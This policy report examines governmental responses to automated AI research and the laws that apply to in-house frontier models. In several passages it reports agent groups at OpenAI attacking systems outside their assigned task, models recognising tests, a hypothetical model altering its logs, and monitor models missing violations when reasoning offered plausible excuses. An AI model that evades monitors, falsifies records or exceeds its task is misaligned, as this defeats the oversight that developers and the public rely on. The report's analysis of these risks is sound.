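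OpenAI had failed to see what a large group of its agents was doing, and laboratories are handing more and more of their research to such groups. These agents were taking a test rather than doing research, but Kokotajlo connected the incident to automated research for senators in September. He told them that the agents had known the attack was outside their assigned task, and that a company that automated its research would run groups hundreds of times larger.

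The first official reactions did not make that connection. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether Britain had adequate rules for reporting incidents of this kind, how confident they were in the companies' tests before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. These are sensible questions about containing AI systems in general, but none of them concerns using such systems to build new ones.

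Parliament also struggled to talk to the officials who knew most. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. It had made the same request in July, and almost two months passed before anyone confirmed it.

In Washington, the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September that a Senate subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the break-in. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also sent Altman a letter that day. The attack had happened about two months earlier, but Jacob Coxon had resigned only the day before. Hawley probably needed more than a day to open an investigation, so the break-in likely explains some of the senators' attention, but nobody can say how much it would have received without the resignation.

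### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had been a researcher at Anthropic for four months when he announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving. He gave up his equity in the company. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, said the race to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives".

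Colleagues still at Anthropic backed Coxon, which made it harder to treat him as one disgruntled employee. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could come in the next few years.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week. Ro Khanna wanted a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft. Anna Paulina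 Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session of Congress, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Moran, who had asked about automated research the year before, was among the more cautious members. He called for "prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish.

A pause would affect research inside laboratories, but most of the other proposals would apply to finished systems or reorganise Congress. The most serious negotiations also moved away from laboratory research. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill, in large part because of Coxon's resignation. Coxon had warned about a race to build self-improving models. But the bill Klobuchar described was about nuclear and biological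 threats, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

Some politicians doubted Coxon himself. Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" on television, but he and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, shared posts that questioned whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that support liberal causes. Coxon replied that the decision had been his own. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

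The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. Many Democrats spoke of it as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

That week in the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to keep the country safer. He had already given the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Neither Burnham nor Jones is on record as talking that week about AI that does AI research.

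### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee heard testimony from Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to superintelligence, that they planned to get there by automating AI research, and that he put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

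He then explained why people might not notice if the resulting systems had the wrong goals. Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they'll behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, but he expected this to become less reliable. Models are also becoming so good at hacking that they might be able to alter the records of what they did.

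Kokotajlo complained that investigators had too little access. He said OpenAI had dealt with several rogue groups of agents, including at least one that seriously compromised the company's own systems. Yet METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, could look into only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises. Kokotajlo also told senators they could check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down by seeing whether its rate of progress toward automated research falls.

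The scientists who had published their paper on intelligence explosions two days earlier were harder for a senator to discount than Kokotajlo, because Pachocki and Clark still held senior posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Kokotajlo was a former employee known for alarming forecasts.

### The AISI letter

Britain had people inside government who could explain the subject. In May 2026 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her awake. On 29 November the institute's two directors sent the new prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which became public the next day at his request.

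The directors told Burnham that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they were "highly uncertain", but their central judgement was that, if nothing changes, AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

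Part of their case was the amount of work AI agents were doing. At the start of the year, the average OpenAI researcher directed about half a working day of agent labour each day. By autumn it was nearly six working days. Inc. Russia (2026) adds that in September the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. No one can check that much work by hand, so companies have other AI systems check it. The directors pointed out that this makes even partial automation risky, because a mistake that gets past the checks can end up in the next generation of models.

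ai-monitor reports figures from the letter on how the checking is going. Anthropic has around 30,000 agents working at once on an internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity, and people looked at roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000. This sounds alarming, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flags were false alarms, or whether staff picked out the worst cases.

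The results on AI supervisors are more troubling. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra judged another model's conduct, it missed 19% of the known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, possibly because that reasoning contained plausible excuses. Astra also identified 85% of AISI's runs as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. This supports the first of Kokotajlo's three reasons and means that AISI's own tests may be weaker evidence than they seem.

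AISI had much less evidence of its own about speed. It used Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads, OpenAI's figures on its agents, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Much of the evidence that this government body put before the prime minister therefore came from the companies' own measurements, as the directors acknowledged.

AISI's own tests of hacking ability provide one independent check. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. The tests don't show that automated research caused this acceleration.

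The directors also said what could prove them wrong. Progress could slow if computing power or training data ran short, or if models could not make sense of ambiguous results. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, similarly says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The letter is much more careful than Coxon's post and makes fewer claims about catastrophe.

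### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

Burnham presented the letter's conclusions on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned of "a dangerous tipping point" and specifically mentioned recursive self-improvement, whereas in September he had talked about national security in general. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and was due to speak to Altman.

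Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
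3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four mentions automated research, although Burnham had just described that danger. The second and third could cover it if the final text required laboratories to disclose how much of their research AI does and let outsiders verify this. They could just as easily cover only finished products. AISI may make this more specific, since it plans to publish draft standards that include transparency about automated research. The standards are voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

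The compact's timing is another weakness. Britain does not chair the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. OpenAI would have its automated researcher about four months later if it kept to its schedule. The compact would also need American support, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

Some of the measures do not depend on other countries. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. ITPro quotes Stuart Harvey, a data company's chief executive, who doubts that laboratories will open up voluntarily and thinks Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there. Burnham has so far asked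 the companies to be transparent without threatening any penalty.

### How far London and Washington have gone

Britain has reached the second of the four stages, a place on the agenda. The prime minister spoke about automated research by name, set up a committee on AI, and plans to raise the subject at the G20. Britain has also partly reached the third stage, formal proposals and institutions, because AISI already collects evidence on automated research and has promised standards on it. It hasn't reached the fourth, because nothing Burnham announced on 30 November obliges a laboratory to do anything about its internal research.

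The United States is harder to place because members of Congress are at different stages. Two House members have a bill on this subject, which counts as a formal proposal and goes further than anything Burnham has drafted. Most of their colleagues are at the first stage, awareness, and many of those are aware only of AI danger in general. Hawley's subcommittee, which usually deals with disaster management, heard the full argument about automation, but from a witness. In Britain the initiative came from the top of government, whereas in Washington a few members have acted without their leaders.

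### Reports, incidents and insiders

Written warnings had little visible effect on politicians by themselves. The international report of 2025 got a passage in Kyle's letter, and Anthropic's June essay got an item in a newsletter. AISI's letter had much more effect, but it reached Burnham in the days after a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham believed AI tools had helped to carry out the attack, and he told MPs that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

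The Hugging Face break-in led to letters and an investigation, and gave Kokotajlo a vivid example. But it took weeks to have much effect, while Coxon's post led members of Congress to announce proposals the next day. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser who works on technology and politics, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That seems a plausible explanation, since Coxon's warning was no more technical than many earlier ones and differed in who gave it and what he had given up. The companies saw the opportunity too. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote the day after Coxon's post that the policy window was open and that "We intend to use it."

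Insiders had less influence over what lawmakers took from their warnings. Coxon talked about self-improving models, but senators began work on nuclear and biological threats. The employees' July statement caused far less panic, but it contained a specific request about automated research and led to a bill on that subject. Similarly, Burnham responded to Coxon's resignation with general remarks about national security, and he named recursive self-improvement only after his own officials had explained it.

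Politicians seem to have spoken up after shocks, and to have addressed automated research when they had a technical explanation of it. There are too few cases to be sure, and the shocks came so close together that their effects overlap. But the pattern would help to explain why Washington reacted more loudly than London in September yet was less specific by December. Burnham could turn to AISI, a well-funded institute, for an explanation. Its American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026), or roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

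## What existing laws and proposed bills require

Burnham's request for transparency on 30 November had no legal backing. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does apply to research inside laboratories. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. It does not require them to report how much of their research AI does or how fast that research is going, and it gives nobody the power to stop them.

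Laws on frontier AI more often begin with a model's release. To judge what a measure does about automated research, it helps to ask whether it covers a model that stays in-house, what triggers it, what the company then has to do, who checks, and what a breach costs. These are the answers for the main measures that governments have adopted so far, including the voluntary ones:

| Measure | In-house models? | Trigger | Duty | Check and penalty | Status in December 2026 |
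|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | More than 10²⁶ training operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, send the state summaries of internal-use risk | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
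| Illinois' SB 315 | As far as the company's own framework covers them | Once a year | Independent audit against that framework | Outside auditor | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly those on their way to market | Placing a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risk | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
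| US security reviews | If the company offers them | Company's consent | Let the government test the model | Government testers; no penalty | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Possibly | Signature | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Outside auditor; no penalty | Signed 29 September |

### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

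The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and tells the office about. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so a legislator couldn't get one just by filing a records request.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a bigger gap because it doesn't include faster research itself. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a biological or similar weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company that measured a sharp acceleration in research would have to assess it under SB 53 only if it thought the acceleration could lead to one of those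 disasters. Many safety researchers think it could, but the company makes the first judgement.

Critical safety incidents have a tighter deadline. A developer must report one within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can count as an incident. So can a model deceiving its developer to get past controls, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model's strong performance at research does not by itself count as an incident.

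SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could cover public claims about research speed, such as Anthropic's sentence in August about the factor of 2, but a court would have to find the claim misleading and accept that it was about catastrophic risk.

The law's gaps are partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the job of checking it. The paper lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to respond to. One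 of its writers now works at the state emergency office and another at Anthropic.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for a leading laboratory. Bad publicity may deter a company more than the fine does.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's pattern, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The original text, written by state legislator Alex Bores, required independent safety testing, and Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes the bill as "severely weakened" on its way into law.

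Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits for developers there from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules. The auditor compares what a company does with what its own framework promises. That should catch a company that sets a limit on automated research and then ignores it. If the framework has no such limit, or the company has recently loosened it, the auditor has nothing to object to.

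The first Illinois audits could also come too late to serve as a warning about automated AI research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about when those audits could arrive.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines but mostly does not cover in-house models. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place those models on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, a description that reasonably fits an unreleased model used to help build the next one.

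The Act could, however, be read to cover some models that a company uses only internally. Its preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for other people. A model that writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model arguably fails that condition, though the company would answer that the definition already excludes such a model. Until the European Commission or a court decides between these readings, laboratories have little reason to adopt the stricter one.

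The rules become more useful once a company plans to sell the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for assessing risks throughout the model's life, including the months before release. The Code's list of risky capabilities includes automating AI research and development, and its account of how people might lose control includes AI that creates or improves other AI on its own.

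Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory that used a model in-house for six months before selling it in Europe should therefore have assessed the danger from that period. The Commission would normally receive its report around the time of release, after the model had done six months of research.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal from the market. Neither power would directly stop a laboratory in San Francisco from running the model on its own computers.

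### Washington's voluntary measures

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures to legal requirements. In June 2026 the president signed an order that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new model releases. The security review of August 2026 did not change this approach. Tam counts the government's cybersecurity evaluations among the voluntary safeguards.

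On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, objects in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that moral authority is not enough when companies that put safety first risk falling behind. The auditor could still be useful, because access to company records might show how much research the companies have handed to AI, but nobody can fine a company that denies the auditor that access.

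A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for putting the Accord into practice under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American finance has such an organisation, FINRA, which can fine brokers and works under a federal regulator with powers from Congress. An AI equivalent would begin without a federal regulator above it or powers from Congress. The Force is due to report after 120 days, in early 2027.

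In June, the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without needing an AI law. Officials said they acted because Amazon had told them about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In *AI #173*, thezvi argues that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix insecure code, and that older models could find the same weaknesses. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Anthropic had to suspend the models for nearly three weeks.

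The episode had nothing to do with automated research, but it matters for any law on the subject. It showed that the government could act within hours, even against a leading company that disagreed. But thezvi found the technical grounds for the order very weak, and thought the condition for lifting it, fixing the jailbreak, was impossible to meet. A statute could keep the speed while requiring evidence and giving the company a hearing, as some bills now in Congress try to do.

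### Proposals in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December:

| Proposal | In-house models? | Trigger | Main effect | Check and penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes, if the company agrees to testing | A testing agreement with the government | Officials can request data on automated research | CAISI; no penalty | Introduced in August |
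| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 10²⁶ operations, then tiers by revenue and spending | Frameworks, audits, risk reports, emergency orders | Licensed verifiers; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million under an emergency order | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes | Adds recursive self-improvement | Adds disclosure and audits on that subject | Audits | Summary only, 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet clear | Frontier models | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency power to stop a model | Federal government; civil penalties | Outline only, 19 November |
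| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Over $100 million in training costs and at least $500 million in sales | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security; up to $20 million a day | In committee |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Yes | A model that improves itself | Ban until an agency approves | Auditors inside laboratories; criminal penalties | Announced in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | 10²⁵ operations | Pause until a new department has rules in place | New department; up to 20 years in prison | In committee |

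The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, addresses the automation of AI research most directly and is among the least demanding measures. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would track how well AI systems develop later models on their own and would have to test for this ability before a model is deployed. Its evaluators could also ask a company for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed. A government would need these figures to notice a sudden speed-up, and the companies already collect many of them.

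A company could avoid all this by staying out of the programme. MeriTalk reports that Harrigan's office described participation as voluntary and said the bill created no new regulatory mandates. The bill could still do some good, because a laboratory that already works with CAISI might find it awkward to refuse a specific request, though the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

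Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote a much stronger bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the FRONTIER Act as they introduced it in July, with duties that grow with the developer:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents, and publish a report on each new model when it deploys it.
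- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need a public safety framework that covers internal use, and an annual audit. It would also have to report catastrophic risks from its models, again including internal use.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to keep a government-licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time.

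The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which goes beyond the Illinois audit. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court.

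The bill would also replace the improvised approach used in June by making such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons, and a White House that wanted to act quickly might cite one of those reasons even if its real concern was catastrophic risk.

As introduced, the bill had two weaknesses on automated research. It adopted California's concept of catastrophic risk, so an acceleration in research would count only if it could lead to a later disaster. It would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed that version and the speed of research had itself proved dangerous, California could not have filled the gap.

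Trahan has been rewriting both parts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November but had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If that text defines recursive self-improvement as research with almost no people involved, the new duties may not begin until a laboratory has automated nearly all of its research.

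The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on the same day as Trahan's summary. The outline proposes safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would leave states free to go further. Jacobs also describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy describes companies doing the necessary preparation before a system goes "into wide use", which sounds more like a rule about releases. Whether the bill covers in-house research will depend on its wording, and the sponsors are still taking advice on that.

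The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the event that inspired it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a powerful system after an incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. For the same reason, the bill would not cover an automated research system that a company used only internally.

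Two proposals from the left of the Democratic Party would go much further. Ro Khanna wants to ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled a safeguard or a kill switch would face criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Khanna based the plan on talks with safety non-profits, including METR.

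The success of his ban would depend on how the bill defined recursive self-improvement. A broad definition would outlaw the coding tools every laboratory uses daily, while a narrow one would let companies keep automating most of their research. A workable law would need a measurable limit between the two, such as a maximum share of research decisions made without human review. The agency would then have to measure that share reliably, which even the companies find difficult.

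The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, avoids the problem by using computing power as its test. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. This would plainly cover in-house models, but it would also stop much work unrelated to automated research. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison terms of up to 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also subject companies to a "corporate death penalty".

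### Proposals from outside Congress

California may be the first to gain the power to cap AI self-improvement and order shutdowns. A report of 18 November to Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state both powers, which SB 53 lacks. The report is only advice until the legislature acts on it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a more modest proposal that fits the problem well. Developers would send the federal government confidential reports on the automation of their research every quarter and whenever something important changed. If the ordinary safeguards failed, the government could ask a court to halt a system's development or internal use. Keeping the reports confidential would address Anthropic's objection that publishing the details would help its rivals.

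They would also fill a gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, finds no systematic reporting on how much of AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas. Without these figures, a regulator would have trouble applying any threshold Congress set, however well written.

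A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let federal authorities block the release of models that pose an imminent threat of mass casualties or severe economic harm. The bill would also override certain state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

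By 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also proposing rules for research inside the company. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline includes a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. The wait is the most concrete limit on the pace of research that any large laboratory has suggested. It would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector would only need to know when the model was ready and when researchers began to use it. The rule would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

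### A worked case: research at twice the speed

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco with several billion dollars in revenue finishes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 1 December 2026, its researchers start using the model in their own work. By 15 December, the company's measurements show that research is going twice as fast. The model behaves well, nobody has stolen it, and the company has no plans to release it.

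California is the only place where the company may have to tell anyone about the doubling. The doubling is not a critical safety incident, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. If the company assesses the model's internal use for catastrophic risk, as its framework should require, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services. On the standard schedule, if the last summary was sent at the end of November, the next is due at the end of February. By then the company will have done research that would have taken six months at its old speed. The summary has to cover the risk, but the company could reasonably think that it need not mention the doubling.

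The company probably would not have to notify EU regulators, since it does not plan to sell the model in Europe. If it did, it would have to file the two-week notification because of the computing power used in training, regardless of the model's effect on research. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, but the company would have no incident to report there either if the model behaved well. In Illinois, an auditor might discover the episode in 2028. No federal AI statute requires the company to report anything to the federal government, though it might choose to tell CAISI or the auditor it accepted under the Accord.

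Worried employees could go to the authorities, but SB 53 protects only those who work on managing critical safety risks, and only if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Other employees would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Neither group could be sure that a report about faster research would be protected.

Suppose instead that on 20 December staff discover that the model has been altering its logs to hide its actions during ordinary work, not in a test, and conclude that this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The laboratory would have to report this to California by 4 January. If staff made the discovery after New Year, the laboratory would have to report it to New York within 72 hours. Existing laws would therefore involve a regulator fairly soon after a visible failure of control, but not after an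 acceleration that might make such a failure harder to notice.

Some of the proposed laws would treat the original case differently:

- Under the Monitoring Act, CAISI could ask for the figures if the company had agreed to testing, and the company could decline.
- Under the FRONTIER Act of July, a verifier with access to all records would probably learn of the doubling. It could refer the case to the secretary of commerce only if it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, and faster research alone is unlikely to qualify. Trahan's revision would add a duty to disclose recursive self-improvement, if the final definition covers a laboratory where people still choose the projects.
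- Under ARI's plan, a doubling would almost certainly count as an important change, and the government would hear about it without waiting for the next quarter.
- Under Amodei's outline, researchers might have had to wait until February or March to use the model on its successors. A 90-day wait at the old speed would cost the company 90 days of progress compared with what the new model could have delivered.
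- Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company could not have trained the model in the first place.

Nobody currently has a legal power designed to halt this model. California's attorney general could sue over a missing summary but could not use SB 53 to make the researchers stop. The European Commission could keep the model off the EU market, but the company hasn't tried to enter that market.

That leaves export controls, which the White House used in June against models already on sale. They would suit an in-house model less well. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an order might lock out researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents while their American colleagues kept working. This could slow a laboratory considerably without stopping it. Officials would also need to know that the model existed,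 and they would be relying on the company or one of its employees to tell them.

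## Why governments moved late

In October 2025 OpenAI set dates for automating its own research, and by the following summer Anthropic's model was writing most of the company's code. A bill on automating AI research did not reach Congress until August 2026, and Britain's prime minister did not name the danger until November. Observers have blamed small staffs, slow procedure, disagreement among experts, more pressing issues, rivalry with China, industry money and the design of Congress. Each of these slowed at least one government, but none explains every case. Most of these explanations come from people thinking about Washington, so Britain, California and the EU are useful checks on them.

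### Money and expertise

A government that cannot examine frontier AI for itself depends on what companies choose to tell it. The American testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), gets $10 million a year from Congress. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has "almost six times" the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts a temporary loan that raises CAISI's money to about $15 million this year. Both imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million.

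The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a bare-bones version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre at $67–155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set it up. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but a House spending rule capped the funding at $20 million, less than any of these amounts.

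Because of the shortage, the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry when Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well AI could hack, and the agency that defends the country's power grids and other critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. IFP adds that lawmakers seldom get briefings on frontier AI, and that these tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but it stopped funding the office in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild it.

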